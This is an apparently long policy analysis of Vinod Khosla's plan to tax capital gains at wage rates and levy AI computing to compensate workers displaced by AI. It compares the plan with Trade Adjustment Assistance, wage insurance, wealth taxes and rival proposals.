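| Labour | 25.5% |
| Equipment and software, 2000 | about 20% |
| Equipment and software, 2010s | about 10% |
| Equipment and software, after the 2017 tax law | about 5% |

About half of the decline before 2017 came from more generous deductions for equipment. The 2017 law let companies deduct the full cost immediately, a rule called full expensing. Congress later let the immediate deduction shrink, then restored full expensing in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025).

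Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that people would be best off with tax rates of about 18 percent on labour and 27 percent on capital. Moving from the rates of the 2010s to these would raise employment by 4 percent and labour's share of income by 0.8 percentage points. The welfare gain would be small, equivalent to 0.38 percent more consumption, because people value some of the time they would give up to work.

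Whether investment gains should be taxed like wages depends largely on how strongly saving responds to tax. Acemoglu and colleagues rely partly on studies of wealth taxes in countries such as Denmark and the Netherlands, which found a moderate response. Many theoretical models assume a far stronger response and imply that capital should not be taxed in the long run.

The critics also dispute the measured rates. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, rejected a related MIT report's comparison of taxes on labour and machinery, and warned that heavier taxes on equipment would hold back wages. In June the Cato Institute (2026) denied that the tax code undertaxes capital relative to labour. An earlier Congressional Budget Office study had found higher rates on capital than Acemoglu and colleagues did, mainly because it left out temporary deductions that Congress might not renew. The case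 for leaving them out is weaker now, because Congress made the immediate deduction permanent in 2025, according to the Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions*.

Cheaper machines do not always mean fewer jobs. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* points out that supermarket staff freed from the tills by self-checkouts can do other useful work. Companies that buy machines may also expand and hire. One study that Acemoglu and colleagues cite found that counties whose businesses gained more from faster equipment deductions had 3.3 percent more investment and 2 percent more employment, with no change in wages. But a county's gain could come partly at the expense of other counties, so the national effect may be smaller.

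### Would equal rates change a company's choice?

A corporation choosing between a worker paid $60,000 a year and a machine can deduct either cost immediately, so the corporate tax does not favour one over the other. But income and payroll taxes on the wage equal 22 percent of the employer's cost.

Khosla's higher rate would affect the machine only indirectly. Shareholders who expected to pay more tax might demand a higher return before financing it. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, when a corporation can deduct the cost of equipment immediately and buys it with shareholders' money, the effective tax on the equipment equals the average tax shareholders pay on their returns.

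Equal rates would not change the tax on most of those returns. Households directly own only 37 percent of shares, and Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that only about a fifth of the profits on those shares reaches them as long-term gains or qualified dividends. Raising the tax on that fifth by 17 percentage points would add about 1.3 points to the effective tax rate on equipment. The estimate of a fifth looks low, because most dividends from American companies qualify for the preferential rates. If all the profits that shareholders realised also qualified, the increase would be about 5 points.

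Using the paper's figures, a $100,000 machine costs about $19,100 a year in wear and required returns. Taxing gains at the same rates as wages would add $60 to $245 to that annual cost. This would save a worker's job only if the company was already almost indifferent between the worker and the machine. If the company borrowed to buy the machine, its shareholders' tax on gains would matter even less, and the higher rate would give the company another reason to borrow instead of issuing shares.

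Taxing investment gains at the same rates as wages would raise the cost of the machine in this example by 0.3 to 1.3 percent. Congress's 2025 deductions made a larger change, reducing the yearly cost of business assets by 2.3 percent, which the Congressional Research Service expects to raise investment by 1.4 percent.

The March income tax exemption could do more for workers than the tax on gains. It would cut the tax on the worker earning $60,000 from 22 to 14 percent of the employer's cost. If the exemption drew more people into work and they accepted slightly lower wages, employers would have a reason to hire more of them. The June refund would have less effect, because workers could not count on receiving it.

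### Taxing automation itself

A tax on profit can leave the decision to automate completely unchanged. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry in which each company saves money by replacing workers, but the workers then spend less on what all the companies sell. The gain to one company from automating a little more is:

s − ℓ/N − kα

The saving on each task is s, the spending that the industry loses when a worker is replaced is ℓ, and the number of companies is N. The last term, kα, is the difficulty of automating another task, which rises with α, the share of tasks already automated. Each company ignores most of the lost spending because its competitors bear it.

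Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI costs $30, so replacing the worker saves $70 (s). If displaced workers recover 30 percent of their income and people spend half of their income on the industry's products, the industry loses $35 in sales (ℓ). With many competitors and k set at $100, each company automates 70 percent of its tasks. Their combined profit would be higher if they all stopped at 35 percent.

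In the basic model, a tax on capital income reduces the gains and costs of automation by the same fraction, so companies still automate 70 percent of tasks. A tax of $35 on each automated task would lower that to 35 percent. The model finds that a capital income tax has no effect, rather than a small one, because it leaves out the money companies must raise to buy machines. It also assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas later relax that assumption and still find too much automation. However, a central bank might restore some of the missing spending by cutting interest rates.

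Acemoglu and colleagues also distinguish a tax on automation from a tax on capital. Better machines for tasks that machines already do can raise demand for workers elsewhere in the business, while automating one more task may displace people and save very little. They estimate that a 10 percent automation tax would raise employment by 1.1 percent if Congress left other taxes unchanged. If Congress could also change the tax on capital, they would lower that tax slightly and set the automation tax at about 13 percent. Khosla's rate change would instead raise the tax on capital without adding a tax on automation. His later compute levy comes closer to an automation tax.

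The right tax also depends on what AI does to wages. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider manual jobs. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation*, show that a fixed tax designed for AI that replaces workers does a lot of harm if AI turns out to make them more valuable. They would tax automation when real wages fall and subsidise it when real wages rise. Khosla would change the rate on gains after 2028, regardless of what had happened to wages by then.

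## Would the plan help people who lose work to AI?

A person without income owes no income tax, so an exemption does almost nothing for someone who has lost a job and not found another. The March version of Khosla's plan would mainly help people who were still working. The June version would pay displaced workers directly, which suits them much better, but officials would have to decide which job losses AI had caused. An earlier federal programme for workers displaced by trade required similar proof and failed to reach most of the people it was meant for. If Khosla's revenue estimate were right, the plan could replace half the pay of about 11 million workers who had earned $70,000, but a middle estimate of the revenue would cover fewer than 4 million.

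### A year without work

Suppose an unmarried worker earning $70,000 a year loses the job on 1 January and finds no other work for a year. While employed, the worker owed $6,570 a year in income tax and $5,355 in payroll tax, and took home about $58,000.

| Source of help | Amount over the year |
|---|---|
| March exemption | $0 to $140 |
| Unemployment insurance, 15 percent of pay for 12 weeks | about $2,400 |
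| Unemployment insurance, 50 percent of pay for 26 weeks | $17,500 |
| June plan, if it replaced 50 percent of pay | $35,000 |

Unemployment benefits count as taxable income. A benefit of $17,500 exceeds the standard deduction by $1,400, and the exemption would cancel the 10 percent tax on that amount, saving the recipient $140.

The two rows for unemployment insurance are examples of a state with low benefits and one with more generous benefits. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop after 12. Florida and Arizona replace less than 15 percent of average weekly wages. Many states also cap the weekly payment, so a worker earning $70,000 a year could get less than half of their pay even in a state that normally replaces half.

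The 50 percent in the last row is an assumption, because Khosla promises only "a share" of lost income. At 30 percent the worker would get $21,000, and at 80 percent $56,000. Khosla has not said whether the payment would come on top of unemployment insurance or replace it.

The exemption does more for someone whose year without work starts in July, because that person has half a year's wages in each of two tax years. It would save this worker $6,140 over the two years, including the tax on unemployment benefits. A colleague who kept the same job throughout would save $13,140.

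None of these amounts includes health insurance, which most working-age Americans get through an employer. Edwards (2026) calls it the main obstacle to any long-term unemployment programme. People who lose a job can usually keep the employer's plan for a time, but they must pay the full premium, including the employer's share. For a family, that can exceed $25,000 a year, which would take most of the $35,000.

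### When the exemption would help

Many people who lose a job soon find another that pays less. If the worker in the example took a job at $45,000, the March exemption would save them $3,220 a year, or about an eighth of the $25,000 pay cut. The exemption would be worth far more to someone whose pay fell from just above $100,000 to just below.

A working spouse could also benefit. Suppose the worker on $70,000 is married to someone who earns $60,000, and the $100,000 threshold applies to joint returns. The couple would not qualify while both worked, because they would earn $130,000 together. After the layoff, the exemption would save them the $4,940 in income tax they would otherwise owe on the remaining wage and $17,500 of unemployment benefits.

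Another defence is political. Leibenluft (2026) observes in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* that workers who have already lost their jobs are often badly placed to organise. A tax cut for tens of millions of other people might give the wider plan political support that displaced workers could not provide alone. But the June refunds would come only from money left over after paying displaced workers, so people expecting a refund would have a reason to want strict rules about who counts as displaced.

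### How would anyone prove that AI caused a layoff?

In the op-ed that Kritik Bakis reposted, Khosla promises the money first to "those whose employment is affected by AI". The phrase most clearly covers people who answered customers' calls until their company replaced them with software. But AI also affects employment when a translation agency closes because its clients now use a chatbot, or when a technology company cuts its marketing staff to pay for data centres. A narrow rule would exclude these workers, while a broad one could include almost anybody who lost a job in an industry that uses AI.

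The plan would also not help young people whom employers never hired, the group for whom the evidence of harm is clearest so far. A graduate who cannot find a first job has no lost income, so a benefit calculated as a share of lost income would pay them nothing.

Officials could ask employers whether AI contributed to a layoff, but employers' answers depend on who is asking. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, which tracks the reasons companies give for job cuts, found that they cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 21 percent of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). New York has asked employers since 2025 to disclose on official layoff notices whether AI played a part, but no notice cited it in the first year.

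Both sources could be misleading. A struggling company may prefer to tell investors that it is adopting AI but avoid saying so on a government form. If benefits depended on what employers reported, employers would have a new reason to blame AI, because that would help their former staff at no cost to themselves. If the government charged employers for each job lost to AI, they would have a reason not to blame it.

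More disclosure of AI-related layoffs is coming. Connecticut's law took effect in October, and California's starts in July 2027, although it leaves existing penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). In Congress, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed that companies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. These state and federal reports would be useful for statistics but a weak basis for deciding who gets $35,000, especially since the state notices mainly cover large layoffs.

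### The record of Trade Adjustment Assistance

The United States has already tried compensating workers based on why they lost their jobs. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962, gave extended benefits and free training to people who could show they had lost their jobs because of imports. The original payments, combined with unemployment insurance, could reach 75 percent of a worker's previous wage for a year.

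For more than six years, until November 1969, officials approved none of the 26 applications that workers and firms filed. Congress loosened the programme's rules in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million workers from 1975 to 1981. The Reagan administration then applied the rules more strictly, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in the next two years. Congress expanded the programme again in 2009 and let it lapse in 2022.

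To get help, workers or their representatives petitioned the Department of Labor, and an investigator decided whether imports or a move abroad had caused the layoffs at their plant. Workers at suppliers and customers of affected firms could also qualify. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) points out that investigators could demand confidential company records but still needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. Investigators for an AI programme would have to distinguish layoffs caused by AI from those caused by trade, without customs records to show when the competing product arrived.

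The results depended partly on luck, because some investigators approved far more petitions from the same industry than others did. Appeals could be slow. Brooks-Rubin describes a case brought by former Chevron employees that took four years. The judge then called it an extreme example of the department's failures but "regrettably not an isolated one".

The programme reached few of the people it was meant for. Leibenluft cites an estimate that Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 of them began training. The help was substantial for those who got it. In 2021 the programme spent $441 million on 21,286 participants, or about $20,700 each.

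Whether it worked for them is disputed. In a 2012 evaluation for the Department of Labor, the research firm Mathematica compared participants with similar unemployed workers. After four years, participants had nearly caught up with those workers in earnings and employment, but had not made up for the time they spent in training. Mathematica estimated the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant.

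*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) compares workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with workers whose petitions went to stricter ones. The first group was more likely to get help, for reasons unrelated to their own prospects. On this comparison, trained workers gave up about $10,000 while studying and earned $50,000 more over ten years. This method accounts better for hidden differences between workers, and ten years is a fairer test of training than four that included the Great Recession. The programme's main failure was therefore probably that it reached too few workers, more than any fault in the help it gave.

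### Repairing unemployment insurance instead

Bunn and Muresiano of the Tax Foundation conclude that a special fund for workers displaced by AI would repeat these mistakes. They argue that few people used the trade programme mainly because it is hard to show that trade policy caused a particular layoff, and that it is already similarly unclear which layoffs AI has caused. They would instead improve unemployment insurance, which helps people who lose a job through no fault of their own, whether or not AI was the cause.

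Leibenluft is far more sympathetic to government aid but reaches a similar view. He argues that most help should probably be universal because AI may affect so many kinds of work. He also finds it perverse to treat a well-paid worker displaced by AI much more generously than a low-paid worker who lost a job for another reason. If Khosla's fund replaced half of lost wages, a programmer who had earned $150,000 would get $75,000 a year. A cashier who had earned $30,000 and whose shop closed because of high rents would get $7,500 in total from a state that paid half of wages for 26 weeks.

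But unemployment insurance would need extensive reform. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth cites an official finding from 2022 that almost three-quarters of unemployed people who might have qualified did not apply. Many did not understand the rules or gave up on the application. The system generally excludes freelancers and new graduates. Extra weeks of benefits during recessions depend on triggers that have seldom worked, so Congress has passed temporary extensions nine times. The center doubts that even a reformed system could cope with lasting, widespread job losses, because it is meant to support people between jobs.

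Benefits could target AI's effects without an investigation of each layoff. Leibenluft suggests that people in high-risk occupations could qualify automatically when they lose their jobs. OpenAI has proposed benefits that would expand automatically when displacement rises, according to Fortune (2026). Either approach would pay some people whose layoffs had nothing to do with AI. That seems a reasonable compromise to get the others paid within weeks, given how many workers the trade programme turned away or kept waiting.

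### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at lower pay. From 2009, the trade programme offered it to workers aged 50 and over as an alternative to training. It covered half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Workers qualified only if the new job paid $50,000 or less.

If the worker from the first example were 50 and took the job at $45,000, half the gap would be $12,500 a year. That is over the limit, so the worker would receive the maximum of $10,000 over two years. The March exemption would save the same person $6,440 over that time.

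The evidence for wage insurance is unusually good. Hyman and colleagues followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms and compared those just above the eligibility age of 50 with those just below it. They also looked at workers whose petitions had been denied, to account for other benefits that change at 50, such as easier access to disability insurance. Eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, and the effect faded to zero by the fourth. Over four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, mostly because they went back to work about three months sooner. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that eligible workers accepted lower wages. The government gained more from taxes and lower benefit payments than it spent.

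The results depend on the rules, however. A Canadian trial offered a random sample of displaced workers 75 percent of the gap between their old and new pay, but required them to find full-time work within 26 weeks. Few did, and the effects were modest. In Germany, workers had to apply before starting the new job, and participation stayed low.

The American result might also be weaker at a larger scale. Very few job seekers were eligible, so they could find work sooner without crowding many others out. If millions of people were competing for the same vacancies, some could find work sooner by taking jobs that others would have filled. Wage insurance also pays nothing to people who find no job, and there could be many of them if Khosla is right about AI.

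The think tank Third Way wants to bring back wage insurance. Its *AI Disruption Plan* would cover workers above a certain age who take lower-paid jobs "due to AI disruption", which would again raise the problem of proving that AI caused the job loss. Covering any involuntary job loss would avoid that problem.

### Universal payments

People wouldn't have to prove they lost work to AI to get a universal payment, so it would also reach graduates who never found a first job. But paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. Khosla's $400 billion would give each adult about $1,500 a year, which is less than a worker earning $70,000 would get from three weeks of half pay.

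In one of the largest American trials of such payments, the nonprofit OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. They worked slightly less than a comparison group, by roughly an hour a week. The trial cannot show what would happen if everyone received the money, or if jobs were scarce.

Solon and Gramm (2026) oppose all of these programmes. They argue that earlier efforts to ease people into new jobs did little for them and raised costs for everyone else, and that a new safety net could leave millions idle. The trade programme's history supports part of their argument, but the results for wage insurance do not, because people eligible for it returned to work sooner.

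### The levy on computing and robots

Khosla writes that he is "not a fan of innovation taxes" but thinks his 20 percent "token taxes" on AI computing and robots are the right correction if AI erodes the wages that payroll tax depends on.

Congress would first have to decide what to tax. Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* distinguishes a tax on the stock of computing equipment, such as chips and data centres, from a tax on what it produces, such as tokens and AI services. Khosla's wording fits the second better. The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* notes that the government could tax either data centre operators or users.

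Tokens are easy to count but a poor measure of value. A model may use more of them to make a video than to draft a contract, even though the contract may replace more paid work. A 20 percent tax would probably apply to the price instead. That works when one company sells AI to another, but a company that runs its own model on its own chips makes no sale. Officials would have to estimate a price. Otherwise, large companies could avoid the tax by bringing their AI in-house while small ones kept paying it.

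Robots would be even harder to tax, because a carmaker earns revenue from cars, not from its robots' work. Someone would have to decide how much of each sale came from a machine doing what a person used to do. It is also unclear whether the tax would cover robots installed decades ago. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* describes governments struggling with the same definition problem.

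The rate is not extreme compared with taxes on work. Income and payroll taxes take about 22 percent of what it costs to employ someone earning $60,000, and The AI Daily Brief puts the average for single workers across rich countries at about 35 percent. But the rate is nearly seven times the 3 percent levy on AI revenue suggested by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

Even at 20 percent, the levy would replace only part of the tax lost when AI takes over a job. The worker on $60,000 costs an employer $64,590 and generates $14,200 in federal tax. The levy would raise about $3,900 if AI did the work for 30 percent of that cost, and about $650 if AI did it for 5 percent. The government might collect more tax on the employer's higher profit, but the levy would raise less as AI became cheaper.

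That makes Khosla's estimate of $150 billion to $200 billion a year uncertain even if his forecast is right. To raise that much, the levy would need $750 billion to $1 trillion of taxable revenue. If AI took over 80 percent of the $15 trillion that he says labour earns, customers would have to pay AI companies 6 to 8 percent of what the workers had cost. At 5 percent, the levy would raise $120 billion. If AI took over only a tenth of the work but cost 30 percent as much as people, it would raise $90 billion. AI uses that don't replace workers would add to these sums. Khosla's figure is possible, but it requires AI to spread very widely within about five years without becoming nearly as cheap as he predicts.

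Critics object that the levy would penalise AI adoption. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) warns that higher costs would discourage small firms most, burden useful work such as drug development and weather forecasting, and push investment abroad. The risk to investment depends on the tax's design. A tax on data centres would encourage companies to build them elsewhere, whereas a tax on AI sold to American customers would apply wherever the computers were. American firms could still lose business to foreign rivals that used untaxed AI.

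Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who wants an AI tax to pay for jobs, accepts that the tax might slow AI adoption. He calls this "a feature as much as a bug" because workers would have longer to adapt. A 20 percent levy would probably not slow adoption much where AI is already far cheaper than people. If AI can do $100 of work for $30, the levy raises the price to $36, and the employer still saves $64. The levy would have more effect where the saving is small, and on uses that help workers instead of replacing them.

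Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Future tax policy*, would separate AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use in production. A tax on consumer services resembles a sales tax, while a tax on business use raises costs at every stage of production and can distort how firms make things. By that principle, Congress should tax a household's chatbot subscription and exempt the software that replaces a call centre. The levy would then miss much of the activity Khosla wants to tax. He would have to accept much less revenue, or tax business use anyway and defend the levy as a deliberate way to slow automation.

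### How much would each displaced worker get?

The next table shows the money divided by the number of people receiving payments at one time. The first three rows use Khosla's figures, and the last uses the middle estimate of what his tax changes would raise before the levy.

| Money available each year | 2 million people | 10 million people | 30 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 billion, with no refunds | $200,000 | $40,000 | $13,300 |
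| $325 billion, after full refunds | $162,500 | $32,500 | $10,800 |
| $550 billion to $600 billion, with the levy and no refunds | $275,000 to $300,000 | $55,000 to $60,000 | $18,300 to $20,000 |
| $132 billion, with no refunds | $66,000 | $13,200 | $4,400 |

If 2 million people were out of work because of AI, the plan could easily afford the $35,000 payment. The payments would cost $70 billion a year, leaving $62 billion for refunds even under the middle estimate. If 10 million were out of work, the payments would cost $350 billion a year. Under Khosla's figures, the plan could cover that but would have only $50 billion left for refunds. Under the middle estimate, it could cover little more than a third of the payments.

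With 30 million people out of work, replacing half their pay would cost more than $1 trillion a year, far more than either the $400 billion or the levy would cover. Khosla could replace a smaller share of their pay or limit payments to a few months, but a short limit would suit people looking for another job better than people whose occupation had disappeared.

How long people stay out of work matters as much as how many lose their jobs. McKinsey forecasts that about 11 million Americans may need to change jobs over a decade, or 1.1 million a year. If each needed a year of half pay, the bill would be about $39 billion. If AI instead permanently displaced 80 percent of today's roughly 160 million workers, $400 billion would give each of them about $3,100 a year.

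## Who supports such a plan, and could it become law?

No presidential candidate or member of Congress appears to have adopted Khosla's plan, although several Democrats want parts of it. President Trump would almost certainly veto it, and the Democrats who take control of Congress in January 2027 have too few seats to override him. From 2029, a sympathetic president and bare majorities in both houses could enact most of it. The November 2026 elections suggest that voters will accept higher taxes on large incomes. But Californians rejected a tax on billionaires' assets after opponents spent $378 million fighting it.

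### Khosla's case to voters

According to City AM, Khosla told a forum in Washington that the fear he hears most from people is that AI will take their jobs. Polls suggest that this fear is widespread. In August 2025, 71 percent of Americans surveyed by Reuters/Ipsos said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

Khosla thinks voters who lose their livelihoods may turn against capitalism as well as AI. "Capitalism operates by permission of democracy," he writes in the June op-ed that Kritik Bakis reposted. If lasting mass underemployment led voters to blame capitalism, rich investors could lose far more than the extra tax he wants them to pay.

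Khosla also wants a plan that can win an election, with "radical simplicity" and the backing of 75 million voters. He suggests that a 2028 candidate could promise both to speed up AI and to help most Americans. In March he predicted that people would vote for anyone who offered them no tax on incomes below $100,000.

The March version is easier to campaign on than the June one. A single worker earning $60,000 could see that it would save them $5,020 a year. In June Khosla put displaced workers first, so a candidate could promise everyone else only a share of whatever remained. Even a full refund would average about $1,000 by his figures, or $2,000 if the refunds cost $150 billion.

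The number of voters who would gain is uncertain. The March exemption would cut tax on between 72 million and 87 million returns, and a joint return usually represents two voters, so the number who gain could exceed the roughly 77 million votes Trump won in 2024. But many of these people would vote for the same party anyway, and some would not vote at all.

The timing may not suit a 2028 campaign either. Lichtenberg reported that Khosla told Fortune he expects a "massive drive for structural change" to begin in the early 2030s. If few people had lost work to AI by the election, a candidate would be asking voters to raise taxes on investors because of a forecast. Voters might still agree, since a tax cut is attractive whether or not the forecast is right, but the June payments to displaced workers would matter to very few of them.

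### Who has taken it up?

Senator Maria Cantwell responded coolly to the plan when she shared a panel with Khosla in March. She cited the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 as an example of the near-term work that Congress does better, Munis reported. That law committed nearly $53 billion to the American semiconductor industry. Cantwell agreed with Khosla that people should get access to AI health tools soon, a much smaller commitment than rewriting the tax code.

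Other Democrats have offered large tax cuts without adopting Khosla's plan. Besides Senators Van Hollen and Booker, several possible candidates for the 2028 nomination have promoted their records as tax cutters (Rosenberg, 2026, *Dems Debate Tax Reforms as They Eye an Affordability Agenda*). Van Hollen's bill is the closest to Khosla's plan because it combines an exemption for ordinary workers with higher taxes on the rich.

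Van Hollen's surtax, however, would keep the current gap between the top rates on capital gains and other income. It reaches 12 percent on income above $5 million, whatever the source. According to *Democrats Eye New Wealth Taxes, Even as California Ballot Initiative Falters* (Rainey, 2026), it would raise the top rate on gains from 23.8 to 35.8 percent and the top rate on other income from 37 to 49 percent. Khosla would close the gap by taxing gains like wages, without changing the top rate on wages.

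Some Democratic policy experts dislike the tax cuts themselves and call them "slopulism". Ben Ritz of the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist think tank, argues that a party that wants the government to do things has to let it collect the money. Rosenberg also quotes Ashley Schapitl, a former Treasury official who criticises Booker's plan and would rather fund tax enforcement. The same objection applies to Khosla's March plan, which would spend all the new revenue on an income tax exemption. It applies less to the June version, which would give the money to displaced workers first.

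Conservatives object to the other half of the plan. Bunn and Muresiano, for example, oppose special taxes on AI computing. The Trump administration has shown interest in ending income tax below $150,000, but it is also trying to cut taxes on capital gains. In a 4 December statement, *Trump-Vance Administration Proposes Another Massive Tax Handout for the Ultra-Rich* (2026), the Democratic National Committee attacks the administration's capital gains plans and cites a report that the wealthiest 10 percent would get more than 97 percent of the benefit.

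Khosla combines an exemption that appeals to some in both parties with a tax increase that only Democrats are likely to support. Democrats who voted for the increase would have to give up most of the money for health care, child care and their other priorities.

### The main rivals

OpenAI's April paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, favours higher taxes on capital but offers less detail than Khosla. Lichtenberg noted that it does not specify a corporate tax rate. It also proposes a public wealth fund that would pay returns directly to citizens.

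Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Ro Khanna of California have proposed a tax on wealth rather than income. Their Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act would impose a 5 percent annual tax on the wealth of people worth more than $1 billion. They expect it to raise about $4.4 trillion over ten years, and would use part of the money to pay $3,000 to each person in households with incomes up to $150,000.

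Gavin Newsom, California's governor and a possible presidential candidate, published his plan in June. ABC News' *Newsom urges a national 'billionaires' tax' while fighting one in California* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a minimum tax on people worth more than $100 million, a ban on borrowing against shares to pay for a luxurious life, new inheritance rules and a higher corporate tax. Newsom also wants a national fund to take a major stake in AI companies.

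Casar would adjust the rate of his AI tax so that it paid for public jobs as fast as AI eliminated other work. He supports retraining too, but compares relying on it during mass unemployment to giving swimming lessons on the Titanic.

| Plan | What it taxes | Who pays | Where the money goes | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla, June | Realised gains, later AI computing and robots | Investors who sell, later AI companies or their customers | Displaced workers, then income tax refunds | $400 billion a year from gains, by his estimate |
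| OpenAI | Corporate income, gains and perhaps automated labour | Companies and investors | Safety net, with a separate fund paying citizens | Not stated |
| Sanders and Khanna | Net worth, every year | Billionaires | Payments to households and public services | $4.4 trillion over ten years, by the sponsors' estimate |
| Newsom | A minimum tax on the very rich, and corporate profit | People worth over $100 million, and companies | Retraining, child care, college and health care | Not stated |
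| Casar | AI | AI companies | Public jobs and retraining | Rate varies with job losses |

Khosla's plan would cost him much less than a yearly wealth tax. If the Sanders and Khanna tax applied to his whole fortune of $11.5 billion, he would owe $575 million in the first year. His own plan would tax capital gains at the same rates as ordinary income, which would add 17 percentage points to the tax on his gains. He would have to realise about $3.4 billion in gains in a single year to pay an extra $575 million.

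The difference grows over time. If his assets rose by 7 percent a year and he sold shares only to pay the wealth tax, he would have about $13.5 billion after ten years. Under equal rates, if he sold nothing, he would have $22.6 billion. These figures leave out the income tax he would owe on any shares he sold to pay the wealth tax.

A wealth tax is also harder to put into practice. Officials would have to value private companies every year, whereas a sale produces a price. The Constitution requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax among the states by population unless it is a tax on income, and opponents would argue that a wealth tax is direct. In 2024 the Supreme Court left open whether Congress can treat gains as income before anyone realises them. That could also affect Newsom's minimum tax if it counted unrealised gains. Khosla's plan avoids the problem because a gain from a sale is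 clearly income.

Newsom's targets are the closest to Khosla's. Both want to act at the federal level, have objected to tax-free borrowing, and would give the public a stake in AI companies. But Newsom would spend the money on services, and the uses he lists do not include a tax exemption.

### California's billionaire tax

In November, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires' assets. Khosla had opposed the tax while calling for higher federal taxes. The health workers' union SEIU-UHW put the measure on the ballot and expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly for health care. Billionaires could have spread the payment over five years.

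Lichtenberg reported that Khosla expected the tax to drive rich residents away and compared the state to "a junkie" who wants one shot and ignores the next 20 years. Ignoring interest, the state would have to lose $5 billion a year in other taxes for 20 years to cancel out the $100 billion. Such a loss is conceivable because California depends heavily on rich residents for its income tax, but it would require a large and lasting departure.

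The tax would have applied to people who lived in California on 1 January 2026, so moving after that date would not have avoided it. Khosla's argument therefore depends on people expecting another tax. He said that even those who thought the measure would fail were planning to leave, because "there will be another one". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya estimated that more than $1 trillion of billionaires' wealth had already left. The union's revenue estimate implies about $2 trillion of taxable wealth, so if Palihapitiya was right and the money left before the deadline, the tax might have raised only about half as much.

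A federal tax largely removes this problem. Newsom made the same argument when he opposed Proposition 40 and proposed a national tax, but Khanna called him a "cheerleader for the billionaire class" (Bramwell, 2026, *Khanna Lays Into Gavin Newsom’s Tax Proposal, Setting Up 2028 Battle Lines*).

Khosla's position is consistent, but concern about people moving between states to avoid tax explains only part of it, because a federal wealth tax would avoid that problem just as well. A tax on selling assets also lets him decide when to pay, or whether to pay at all, which suits someone with a fortune in shares.

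Voters rejected Proposition 40, California's proposed wealth tax, by 52.8 to 47.2 percent, according to the count reported on 9 November in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, gave $100 million to the opposition campaign. Opponents spent about 38 cents for every $100 that the union hoped the tax would raise.

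Money was only one reason the measure failed. The California Teachers Association and Planned Parenthood of California, usually allies of the Democratic Party, joined Newsom in opposing it. In June the union backing the measure offered to lower the rate to 2 percent, but Newsom's office still considered the tax flawed, and the talks collapsed.

Californians also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets. Legislators cannot override the ban, although voters could repeal it. The union had already said it planned to try again in 2028. If the ban survives, rich Californians have less reason to leave, which makes Khosla's warning about a second tax somewhat less persuasive.

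The other tax votes were more encouraging for Khosla. Californians voted to keep a higher tax on individual incomes above $371,000, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Voters in Washington state upheld a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Coloradans adopted graduated rates, including 8.4 percent on income above $1 million. Legislatures in Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island approved new taxes on million-dollar incomes.

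These results suggest that voters accept a tax on income more easily than one on assets. They are weaker evidence that Americans would support equal rates on gains. Most of the measures set aside the money for services such as schools and health care, and campaigns spent far less on them than on Proposition 40. Khosla estimates that his plan would take $400 billion a year from investors, which would give them a strong reason to finance a national campaign at least as large as California's. That campaign could include television advertisements about small investors, farms and family businesses.

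### Is the plan reputation management?

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called OpenAI's April paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". According to Lichtenberg, Leicht is accusing OpenAI of using big ideas to look responsible while it builds AI at full speed. The paper's lack of a corporate tax rate supports this accusation, because OpenAI can endorse heavier taxes on capital without committing to pay a specific amount.

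The charge fits Khosla in some ways. When he called politics the biggest danger to AI adoption, one of his examples was a New York bill to stop AI from giving medical or legal advice, according to Munis. To provide the near-free medical care and legal aid in his June plan, the federal government would probably buy technology from companies like those he invests in. The plan sets no limits on how companies develop AI or how quickly they replace workers, and "accelerate AI" comes first in the platform he suggests for a candidate.

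Khosla has disclosed his financial interest in OpenAI more clearly in some articles than in others. The author's note on his op-ed in The Information says his firm is an investor in OpenAI. In Kritik Bakis's repost of his Financial Times piece, he mentions OpenAI only as an innovation he has studied, and the note at the end calls him the founder of Khosla Ventures.

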